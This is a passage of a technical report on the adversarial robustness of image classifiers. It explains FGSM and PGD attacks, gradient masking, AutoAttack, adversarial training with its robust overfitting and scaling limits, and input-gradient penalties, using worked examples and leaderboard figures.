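# Adversarial training compared with curvature-based and optimiser-based methods for neural network robustness

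## Adversarial examples and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a neural network misclassifies it. Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in 2013. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) contains the best-known illustration, a photograph of a panda that the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled correctly with 57.7% confidence. The researchers shifted the pixel values by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, a change that people cannot see, and GoogLeNet then labelled the picture a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

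Most defences against adversarial examples change how the network learns. Comparing them requires some terminology and a reliable test of robustness, which has proved surprisingly hard to design.

### The classifier, the loss and the allowed changes

An image is a list x of d numbers between 0 and 1. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, d is 3,072 (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). A classifier with weights θ turns x into one score per class, z₁ to z_K, and its answer is the class with the highest score. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the usual training loss is the cross-entropy

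$$L(\theta, x, y) = -\log p_y ,$$

where y is the correct class. The loss is close to zero when the network is confident and right, and it grows without limit as the probability of the correct class shrinks. Training adjusts θ to lower L. An attacker leaves θ alone and adjusts x to raise L.

The attacker needs a limit, since otherwise swapping the panda for a real gibbon would count as an attack. The usual limit is a set of allowed perturbations δ,

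$$\Delta_p = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon\},$$

with perturbation radius ε and a norm that fixes how to measure size. Under the ℓ∞ norm, every pixel value may move, each by at most ε. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes, so an attacker can spend the whole allowance on a handful of pixels. Radii in different norms are not comparable. Moving all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length 1.74 and ℓ1 length 96, far outside an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. But that ℓ2 radius lets the attacker move one single value by half its range, which an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 forbids.

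Most published comparisons use the settings of a public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) introduced in *RobustBench*, with radii small enough that the true label should stay the same:

| Images | Norm | Radius ε |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 8/255 (about 3% of the range of each value) |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ | 4/255 |

There is less agreement about ℓ1. *Auto-ART* (2026), which tests networks under several norms, uses ℓ1 radii of 1, 3, 5 and 10.

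Real attackers are not limited to these sets and can rotate an image or put a sticker on a road sign. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) accept that resistance to norm-bounded changes does not carry over to realistic attacks, but they think a network without that resistance will almost certainly fail against those attacks too. The norm-bounded test is therefore a minimum requirement, and it is defined precisely enough for different laboratories to run the same test.

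Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is ideally the share it classifies correctly under every perturbation in the set. In practice, the term means the share it classifies correctly under a specified attack at a specified radius. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) traces that usage to Mądry and colleagues, whose attack is described below. Robust accuracy depends heavily on the radius. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), one low-compute form of adversarial training reached a robust accuracy of 44.4% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 19.1% at 16/255 and 6.8% at 32/255.

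### FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the panda paper, takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

A forward pass through the network computes the loss, and a backward pass computes the input gradient, which gives for each pixel value how fast the loss would rise if that value rose. The attack keeps only the sign of each gradient entry and moves every pixel value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss were exactly linear in x, no other perturbation within the ℓ∞ radius could raise it more. The attack takes two passes in total.

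Goodfellow and colleagues used the same linear picture to explain why such tiny changes matter. Take a linear score w·x with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m. Shifting each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by εmn, so the effect grows with the number of inputs even though each input still shifts by only ε. With 3,072 inputs, an average weight magnitude of 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the score changes by almost 1.

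Deep networks are only roughly linear, though, and at the edge of the allowed set the gradient may differ a good deal from the gradient at x. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore recomputes it along the way. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. For the ℓ∞ norm the update is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\Delta}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

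Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a random point in the allowed set around x. At each iteration, it computes the gradient at the current point and takes a step of size α, which is smaller than ε. For ℓ∞, the projection Π then moves any value more than ε from its original back to the nearest permitted value. For ℓ2, the step follows the gradient scaled to unit length, and the projection shrinks any perturbation longer than ε to length ε. The number after the name gives the number of steps, so PGD-10 takes ten steps and requires about twenty passes through the network, one forward and one backward per step.

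In the same 2017 paper, one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the same network's robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20. The measured accuracy fell because attacks with more steps found adversarial examples that shorter searches had missed.

A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but a failed attack does not prove that there is none. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, which a better attack may lower. Croce and colleagues note that computing the true value is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Mathematical certificates give a lower bound, but it is often far below the true value, so comparisons between defences rest mostly on upper bounds. The ten networks that *Auto-ART* took from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard have robust accuracies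 from 43.21% to 70.69% at 8/255, measured with a stronger set of attacks than PGD-20.

### Gradient masking, AutoAttack and adaptive attacks

An upper bound can be too loose to be useful. The usual cause is gradient masking, in which the network's gradients stop the attack from making progress or steer it in the wrong direction, even though adversarial examples still exist nearby.

A network with one input is enough to show it. Let the correct class lead its rival by the margin

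$$m(x) = 1 - 200\max(0,\,x-0.05) + 200\max(0,\,x-0.06),$$

so that the network is right wherever m is positive, and let the loss be log(1 + e^(−m)). The test input is x = 0 and the radius is 0.1. From −0.1 up to 0.05 the margin is exactly 1, and the gradient at the test input is exactly zero. FGSM adds nothing, and PGD started at 0 never moves. An evaluator who relied on either would record this input as robust. But the margin drops to −1 between 0.05 and 0.06, and every x above 0.055 is an adversarial example.

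Adding a gentle slope of 0.5x to the margin gives the gradient a direction, and it is the wrong one. PGD now walks left to −0.1, where the margin is 0.95, and stays there. Blind guessing does much better: about 22% of the interval is wrong, so ten random draws hit an error roughly nine times in ten. (In 3,072 dimensions the bad region can fill a vanishing share of the set, and guessing becomes hopeless.)

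Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, listed five symptoms of masking:

- one-step attacks beat many-step attacks;
- attacks that use no gradients beat attacks that do;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss;
- a larger radius brings no more successes;
- even an unlimited radius leaves some inputs correctly classified.

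The flat version of the toy network shows all of these symptoms except the one-step symptom, since FGSM and PGD fail on it equally. The absence of one symptom is therefore weak evidence against gradient masking, and so is the absence of all five. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, even though it misses some cases of masking.

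Croce and Hein (2020) designed AutoAttack to catch these failures with a fixed procedure that needs no tuning. As described in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, it combines four attacks. The first three are white-box attacks, which use the network's weights and gradients. Each run of these attacks takes 100 iterations. The fourth is a black-box attack, which only submits inputs and reads the network's output scores.

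1. APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with a self-adjusting step. The step starts at 2ε. At set checkpoints the algorithm halves it if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, and then resumes from the best point so far.
2. Targeted APGD-DLR uses the same search with another loss, the difference of logits ratio, and aims in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
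3. Targeted FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that carries the input across the boundary into a chosen wrong class, again for nine classes. It succeeds if that perturbation fits within ε.
4. Square Attack searches at random, with up to 5,000 queries and no gradients at all.

The second loss is there because cross-entropy has a blind spot. Its gradient fades to nothing as p_y approaches 1, and multiplying every score by a large constant pushes p_y to 1 without altering a single decision. In finite computer arithmetic the gradient then becomes exactly zero, as in the toy network. For a target class t, the replacement is

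$$-\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - (z_{\pi_3}+z_{\pi_4})/2},$$

where π₁, π₃ and π₄ are the classes with the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest scores. Rescaling the scores multiplies top and bottom alike and cancels out.

AutoAttack runs its four attacks in sequence, each on the inputs that survived the previous ones, and an input counts as robust only if all four fail. When Croce and Hein tested published defences with it in 2020, almost all had lower robust accuracy than originally reported. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) drops one of the attacks, FAB, and tests only a quarter of the images to save computing time. Its figures are about 0.5% above the leaderboard's, so a gap of that size between two papers may not reflect a real difference in robustness.

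Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test, but a fixed test can miss failures that its designers did not foresee. An adaptive attack is designed for the particular defence it faces. If a defence cleans up each image with a filter that has no useful derivative, the attacker can run the filter on the forward pass and treat it as if it did nothing on the backward pass, which restores a workable gradient. If the defence adds random noise, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, concluded from thirteen case studies that this work cannot be automated. RobustBench handles the problem partly by excluding networks with zero gradients, random components or an optimisation loop at test time. It also raises a warning when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2% after the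 gradient attacks have finished.

### Curvature in the inputs, sharpness in the weights

The loss L(θ, x, y) depends on the weights θ and the input x. Researchers call the loss landscape "flat" or "sharp" with respect to either, so the two senses are easy to confuse.

Input curvature describes how fast the input gradient changes near x. Hold the weights fixed and expand the loss around the input:

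$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \nabla_x L^{\top}\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H_x\,\delta .$$

Here H_x is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. If the gradient and the Hessian are both small, and the approximation holds over the whole allowed set, then no allowed δ can raise the loss by much. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) uses this reasoning to treat a flatter loss around the input as a sign of robustness. The approximation has to hold over the whole set because a loss that is flat at the input can still rise elsewhere in the set. In the toy network, the gradient and Hessian are both zero at the test input and again at x = 0.08, where the answer is wrong. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses work by Walter and colleagues, who report that adversarial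 examples for real networks can also lie in flat regions that the network confidently misclassifies.

Weight sharpness describes how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly and the inputs stay put. A common definition takes the worst case within a small radius ρ,

$$\max_{\|v\|\le\rho} L(\theta+v, x, y) - L(\theta, x, y),$$

averaged over the training data. Others take the average over random changes, as *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) does with Gaussian noise. An attacker who alters images never touches θ, so any benefit of low sharpness for robustness has to come about indirectly.

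Rescaling a network's weights can change the curvature of the loss in weight space without changing the network's robustness. In a network with ReLU units, which output max(0, a) for an input a, multiplying one layer's weights and biases by ten and dividing the next layer's incoming weights by ten leaves every output unchanged. The input curvature and robust accuracy therefore stay the same, but the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the next layer's weights grow a hundredfold. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) builds on this old objection to flatness measures. It constructs a counterexample, at a global minimum of the training loss, in which a published robustness certificate based on weight flatness fails by a factor of more than 210.

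Trained networks show a similar gap. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) studies the sudden collapse in robustness that can occur during adversarial training with one-step attacks. Along a straight line in weight space from an averaged copy of the network to the collapsed one, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level, while robustness to PGD-10 fell by 69–77%. A flat training loss therefore does not guarantee robustness. Seeking flat weights may still help in practice, but that claim needs to be tested with attacks on the inputs.

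The defences compared in this report change training in different ways. Adversarial training generates adversarial examples against the current network at each step and trains on them. Gradient penalties add a term to the training loss that keeps the input gradient small, while curvature penalties add one that keeps the gradient from changing quickly around each input. Optimiser-based methods, mainly sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), change the weight-update rule to favour weights whose loss rises little when they shift.

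## The case for adversarial training

Adversarial training puts the attacker inside the quantity that training minimises. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on unaltered images small. Mądry and colleagues replaced each image's loss with the highest loss that any allowed perturbation can produce:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

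The inner maximisation is an attack on a fixed network. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, except that the network learns from the worst version of each image. Problems of this min-max form go back to work that the statistician Abraham Wald began publishing in 1939. The form is useful here because a small inner maximum rules out every attack in the set. With the cross-entropy loss, an inner maximum below log 2 (about 0.69) means the correct class keeps more than half the probability under every allowed perturbation, so no attack within the radius can succeed on that image.

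### One training step

For CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, a step in the 2017 recipe runs as follows.

1. Take a batch of training images.
2. Hold the weights fixed and attack each image with PGD-7, using steps of size 2/255.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images with their original labels, take its gradient with respect to the weights, and update the weights to lower it.
4. Discard the attacked images and draw the next batch.

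The attack has to run again at each training step because the weights have changed, and a perturbation that fooled the old network may not fool the new one. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarting PGD several times per batch, since each image gets a new random start the next time it is used. Each training step takes 16 network passes, compared with two for ordinary training.

### Why the attacked batch gives a usable gradient

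The update in step 3 treats the perturbation as fixed, although the worst perturbation shifts whenever the weights do. Danskin's theorem, a result from 1967, justifies the shortcut. Write φ(θ) for the highest loss in the allowed set around one image. If a single perturbation δ* attains it and the loss is smooth in θ, then

$$\nabla\varphi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y).$$

A small change in the weights moves the worst-case perturbation δ*, but because δ* maximises the loss, this shift has no first-order effect on the loss.

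For example, a model with one weight θ might have the loss θδ − δ²/2, plus a constant, where the perturbation δ can be anywhere between −2 and 2. At θ = 1 the worst perturbation is δ = 1. With δ held there, the loss rises with θ at a rate of 1, which equals the slope at θ = 1 of the exact worst-case loss, θ²/2 plus the same constant.

Now suppose a weak attack stops at δ = 0.2. The computed slope is 0.2, and training corrects the weight five times too slowly. If the attack never leaves δ = 0, the slope is zero and training stalls. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns about this failure. If the attack ends at δ = −0.5, the slope has the wrong sign and the update increases the worst-case loss.

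Real networks do not meet the theorem's conditions. ReLU units make the loss non-differentiable at some points, and PGD finds local maxima, none of which is guaranteed to be the global maximum. Mądry and colleagues replied that the neighbourhood of a local maximum can be treated as a smaller allowed set. The theorem then applies within that neighbourhood, and the update at least lowers the loss at the adversarial example PGD found. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) concedes that the theorem does not strictly apply and relies on the training working in practice.

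The original argument also contains an error. Mądry and colleagues claimed that the gradient at any maximiser gives a direction in which the worst-case loss falls, but *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gave a counterexample. The claim can fail when two perturbations tie for the highest loss. Suppose their weight gradients are (1, 2) and (1, −2). A small step of size η against the first gradient lowers the first loss by 5η but raises the second by 3η, so the worst case rises by 3η however small the step. A step against the average of the two gradients, (1, 0), lowers both losses by η.

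Near-ties are probably common, even if exact ties are rare. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many maxima that were far apart but had almost the same loss. They found this encouraging, because it suggests that PGD rarely misses a much worse perturbation. But it also means that lowering the loss at one maximum may leave, or even create, an equally bad one elsewhere.

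Latorre and colleagues proposed a remedy that finds several adversarial examples per image. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the next step as a search for the best linear combination of these examples' gradients. On CIFAR-10, the method gained robustness faster than PGD training early on. But PGD training did better on networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalisation (layers that rescale the signals inside the network). Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain why, so the case for the standard update is mostly experimental.

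The experiments are clearest about what happens when the inner attack is too weak. Mądry and colleagues also trained the CIFAR-10 network from the previous section against FGSM instead of PGD-7. At 8/255, the two versions compare as follows:

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD-7 | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained network did better on attacked images than on clean ones, which should not happen if the attack is doing its job. FGSM produces such a narrow range of perturbations that the network can learn to recognise them and read off the label. At small radii, where the loss is close to linear, FGSM finds nearly the same perturbations as PGD and the problem fades. (Later one-step methods avoid the collapse with extra safeguards, which matter mainly for training cost.)

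### The argument for it

Supporters of adversarial training first point out that every training step, like a robustness test, searches the allowed set for the most damaging perturbation. The objective does not require the loss to be flat or nearly linear around the input. If the loss rises sharply halfway to the edge of the allowed set, PGD may find the rise and training may remove it. A penalty computed only at the input can miss it, as with the toy network in the previous section.

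An adversarially trained network may learn to resist only the attack it trained on, as happened with FGSM. For PGD, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that a network robust to it would resist any attack that uses only gradients of the loss. The conjecture has held up fairly well. Their paper reported 45.8% accuracy under PGD-20, and RobustBench now lists their method at 44.04% under AutoAttack, which came three years later. Croce and colleagues described this network and one trained with TRADES, a variant that balances clean and adversarial loss, as widely accepted defences that had withstood many thorough evaluations. They also cautioned that researchers had tested new attacks on those same few networks so often that some attacks might have become fitted to them.

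Adversarial training also needs a larger network than ordinary classification does, because the decision boundary must avoid a whole box of perturbed images around each original, rather than a single point. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the networks assigned every image to the same class, although they could learn the digits well from clean images. On CIFAR-10, making the network ten times wider raised clean accuracy after PGD training from 79.4% to 87.3%, but raised robust accuracy under PGD-20 only from 43.7% to 45.8%.

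### Robust overfitting

A low worst-case loss on the training images still has to carry over to new images, and here adversarial training behaves unlike ordinary training. In ordinary deep learning, longer training rarely hurts test accuracy. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the 2017 CIFAR-10 experiment and followed robust accuracy on the test set throughout. It peaked at 56.8% under PGD-10 shortly after epoch 100, when the schedule cut the learning rate for the first time. Then it fell to 48.6% by the end, while the loss on attacked training images kept improving. They named the effect robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried:

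| Images | Norm and radius | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

"Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning" recommends early stopping, which means keeping the weights from the point where robust accuracy peaks. Picking that point on the test set would leak information, so the researchers held out 1,000 training images to choose it. With a ResNet-18, a fairly small standard network, this gave 53.1% robust accuracy, against 53.3% for the checkpoint that scored best on the test set.

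TRADES reported 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which seemed a large advance on plain PGD training. Rice and colleagues then got 57.7% with plain PGD training by stopping it early, using the same architecture and the same PGD-20 test. When they trained TRADES to the end, it overfitted too. They concluded that early stopping could match nearly all the algorithmic gains published since 2017. Any claim that a rival method beats adversarial training should therefore use an early-stopped baseline, which some older comparisons do not.

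Other standard remedies for overfitting did worse than early stopping. Rice and colleagues tried penalties on large weights, cutout (masking a patch of each image) and mixup (training on blends of two images). When training ran to the end, the best of these reached 51.2% robust accuracy, and combining them with early stopping added little. Smoother learning-rate schedules made the decline more gradual but never reached the same peak. Wider networks raised both the peak and the final accuracy but did not close the gap between them.

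More data did help. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 photographs labelled by an ordinary classifier, and the best checkpoint's accuracy rose to 59.8%. Accuracy still varied considerably from epoch to epoch, so early stopping remained useful. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) reports that robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 disappeared completely once training included 500,000 such images.

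### The current leaders

Since then, the top entries on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard have used adversarial training with very large amounts of extra data, mostly images from generative models. These are selected entries as of April 2026, at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The two numbers in a WideResNet's name are its depth in layers and its width multiplier.

| Network | Parameters | Data beyond CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
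|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | about 365 million | 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| WideResNet-82-8 | 79 million | 300 million synthetic images | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 50 million synthetic images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | extra photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| WideResNet-34-20 | about 185 million | none | 86.10% | 58.09% |
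| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | none | 85.29% | 57.14% |

Sizes marked "about" are estimates from the parameter counts of other WideResNets. The fourth and sixth rows come from the same 2020 paper and use the same architecture. Extra photographs raised robust accuracy by almost nine points and clean accuracy by almost six. More data can also make up for a smaller model, as a ResNet-18 with 100 million synthetic images reaches 58.50%, slightly more than the best entry that uses CIFAR-10 alone.

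The second-placed entry adds an operation to the leading network after training. It scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would put it first, but only 73.10% under a stronger evaluation. The leading entry dates from 2024 and, as of April 2026, had gone unbeaten on the leaderboard for about two years.

### Scaling and the remaining ceiling

*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that making adversarially trained networks larger did not bring proportionate gains in robustness. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, who also trained the current leading model, studied model size and data together in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). They trained eight WideResNets of 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images, and varied the quality of the images. With rare exceptions, each network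 saw each image only once.

Their main formula predicts the test loss L from the number of parameters N and the number of training images D:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'.$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the data grow. E′ is the loss that remains when both are unlimited. Lower-quality images raise both B′ and E′. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures image quality by comparing synthetic with real images, and is zero when the two sets match.

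With good synthetic images, extra compute is best split almost evenly between a larger network and more images. The ideal network size N grows as compute to the power 0.48 and the ideal number of images D as compute to the power 0.52, so ten times the compute calls for a network about three times larger and about 3.3 times as many images. With the worst images, the exponent for N rises to 0.73 because more bad data is of little use. Overfitting also starts sooner on poor images, even though the network never sees the same image twice. Synthetic data therefore does not eliminate overfitting, which now depends largely on how well the generator imitates real photographs.

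The formula showed that the previous record-holding network, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its training budget. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same budget to train a 79-million-parameter network on more images, which raised robust accuracy by about one point. Their larger run then produced the 73.71%.

But the same formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited data of CIFAR-10 quality. Reaching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024. That is several hundred million times what the leading network used, which was about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations by the researchers' own formula for compute (7,822 × N × D).

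That extrapolation is somewhat suspect because the largest run behind the fit used around 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations, about four billion times less than the predicted requirement, and every run used the same family of networks and the same training recipe. The formula predicts well on two sets of synthetic images that the researchers held out when fitting it, but it cannot predict the effect of a better algorithm or architecture. It looks credible as a forecast of the gains from a hundred times more compute, but much less credible as a law about the ultimate limit.

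Bartoldson and colleagues also checked the predicted plateau by examining the attacked images. AutoAttack fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team tried to classify those images and got about 64% right on average. Assuming they would also have recognised the 7,371 images that the network got right, their accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. The team, with GPT-4 as a fourth judge, classed 727 of the attacked images as invalid because they no longer clearly showed their labelled class. In 39% of those, the attack had turned the picture into a recognisable picture of something else, which the standard radius is supposed to be too small to allow.

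Three raters from one team are weak evidence for a precise limit on human accuracy, and the images were made by attacking the network, not the raters. But the finding that some attacked images are invalid doesn't depend on the exact percentage. Removing them raises the network's accuracy to 79.49% and the estimated human accuracy to 96.46%. The gap stays at about 17 points, so invalid images don't explain why the best networks remain so far below people, though they can explain why a perfect score is out of reach.

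Some newer work tries to make models more robust by using more compute at inference. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), which mostly tests small vision-language models, finds that this can improve performance under attack if training has prepared the model to use the extra compute. The paper treats adversarial training as one way to prepare the model, but recommends it mainly for security applications because it can harm performance on other data.

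### Outside the training radius and norm

Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness to perturbations outside the set used in training. Mądry and colleagues tested their networks at other perturbation radii and found equal or better accuracy at smaller ones. Accuracy fell beyond the training radius, and for the MNIST network, trained at a radius of 0.3, it dropped sharply just past that value.

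The weights of that MNIST network suggest why. Of the 32 filters in its first layer, training had left only three in use, and each had shrunk to a simple threshold: ignore any pixel below a certain brightness and pass on the rest. A black background pixel that an attacker lightens by 0.3 stays below the threshold and has no effect. Lighten it somewhat more and it gets through. This is a sensible defence against the attack in training, and it is closely tailored to that attack's size. (The researchers tried building the same features into a network by hand, without adversarial training. PGD fooled the result on every test image.)

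Mądry and colleagues also reported good resistance to ℓ2 perturbations on MNIST, although the network was trained only against ℓ∞ ones. That result needs caution because they measured it with PGD, which relies on gradients. A thresholded pixel has a zero gradient until it crosses the threshold, which can cause gradient masking.

On natural images, the evidence that robustness transfers between norms is poor. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off in which better robustness to ℓ∞ attacks typically weakens robustness to ℓ2 attacks, and cites earlier work in which robustness fell sharply when the training and test norms differed. Its method trains a separate copy of the network for each norm, periodically averages the copies' weights, and loads the average back into each copy. The paper reports a better balance between norms than earlier methods achieved, but the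 network still has to train on each kind of attack it is meant to resist.

RobustBench tests each network under the norm used in its training, so the leading network's score of 73.71% does not measure robustness to ℓ2 attacks, larger perturbations or rotated images.

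## The case for penalising the input gradient

Adversarial training spends most of its computation searching for damaging perturbations. If the loss is close to linear within the allowed set of perturbations, a formula gives the worst-case loss without a search, and training can minimise it directly. The gradient-norm penalty is based on this idea and lets the network train only on unaltered images.

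### The first-order estimate

Write g for the input gradient. Near x, a perturbation δ changes the loss by about g·δ, the sum of the products gᵢδᵢ. FGSM, the strongest ℓ∞ attack on a linear loss, moves each input value by ε in the direction of gᵢ's sign. Each value then adds ε|gᵢ| to the loss, so

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} g\cdot\delta = \varepsilon\sum_i |g_i| = \varepsilon\,\|g\|_1 .$$

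Within an ℓ∞ radius ε, then, the loss rises by at most about ε times the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, give the general rule that an attacker limited in the ℓp norm can raise the loss by about ε times the ℓq norm of the gradient, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For an ℓ2 attacker, this is ε times the gradient's Euclidean length. Random noise does much less damage because the contributions from individual input coordinates have random signs and mostly cancel, while an attacker chooses the perturbation so that they all add up.

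A classifier with two classes and three input features shows how good the estimate is. The correct class leads by the margin m = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃, and the loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). At a point where m = 1, the loss is 0.313 and the gradient is (−0.54, 0.81, −0.27), with an ℓ1 norm of 1.61.

| ℓ∞ radius | Estimated rise in loss | Actual worst-case rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0161 | 0.0165 |
| 0.1 | 0.161 | 0.200 |
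| 0.2 | 0.323 | 0.485 |

At a radius of 0.2, the estimated loss under attack is 0.636. This is below log 2, so the classifier should still be correct, but the attack lowers the margin to −0.2 and the classifier is wrong. The scores here are exactly linear in the inputs, so the error in the estimate comes entirely from the curvature of the loss function. In a deep network, the scores are also nonlinear in the inputs, which is another source of error.

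The penalised training objective is

$$L(\theta,x,y) + \lambda\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\|_1 .$$

With λ = ε, this is the first-order estimate of the worst-case loss that adversarial training minimises. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also showed that when a network trains on an equal mix of clean and FGSM images, the average of the two losses is, to first order, the clean loss plus ε/2 times the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient. At small radii, training with the penalty and one-step adversarial training therefore have nearly the same objective.

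They checked this on CIFAR-10 with small convolutional networks, attacking at 0.5% of the pixel range, about a sixth of the standard radius. Networks trained with the penalty, one-step attacks or PGD-7 all had almost the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability, though one would expect these methods to agree at such a small radius. Penalising the ℓ1 norm or the ℓ2 norm also made little difference, because the two norms of the gradient rose and fell together. This favours the penalty, since adversarial training carries over poorly from one norm to another. However, as training went on, gradient norms fell on the training images but rose on the test images, so a penalty on the training images may do less at test time.

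### When a small gradient is enough

Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, worked out what a network needs besides a small gradient. They measure the loss as the highest wrong-class output minus the correct-class output, written ℓ(x), which is negative when the network is right. Let ω(ε) be the most by which the true loss can exceed the linear estimate within radius ε. For an ℓ∞ attacker, no adversarial example exists within the radius if

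$$\ell(x) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla \ell(x)\|_1 + \omega(\varepsilon) < 0 .$$

Suppose the correct class leads by 0.5 and the gradient has an ℓ1 norm of 10. At a perturbation size of 8/255, the second term is 0.31. If ω is 0.1, the total is −0.09 and the input is safe, but if ω is 0.3, the total is positive and safety is no longer guaranteed.

Ordinary training takes care of the first term by widening the lead, and the penalty shrinks the second. Neither directly controls ω. In the flat toy network from the first section, ω is 2, enough to outweigh a lead of 1 even though the gradient is zero. Researchers can only estimate ω for real networks, by sampling, so the inequality explains robustness better than it certifies it. (Curvature penalties, the subject of the next section, target ω itself.)

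### Differentiating a gradient

Training requires the derivative of the penalty with respect to the weights, and the penalty itself contains a derivative. In 1991, Drucker and LeCun published a two-stage method for computing the penalty's derivative, called double backpropagation, which they used to improve accuracy on new data.

1. A forward pass computes the loss and a backward pass computes the input gradient g. The software keeps a record of every operation in both passes.
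2. The software adds the norm of g to the loss and backpropagates through the whole record, including the first backward pass, to reach the weights.

For the ℓ1 penalty, let s be the signs of g. The second stage computes ∇_θ(s·∇ₓL), which describes how the slope of the loss in the FGSM direction changes as the weights change. It never has to build a full matrix of second derivatives. Still, Finlay and Oberman considered double backpropagation impractical for large networks in 2019, and replaced it with a finite difference:

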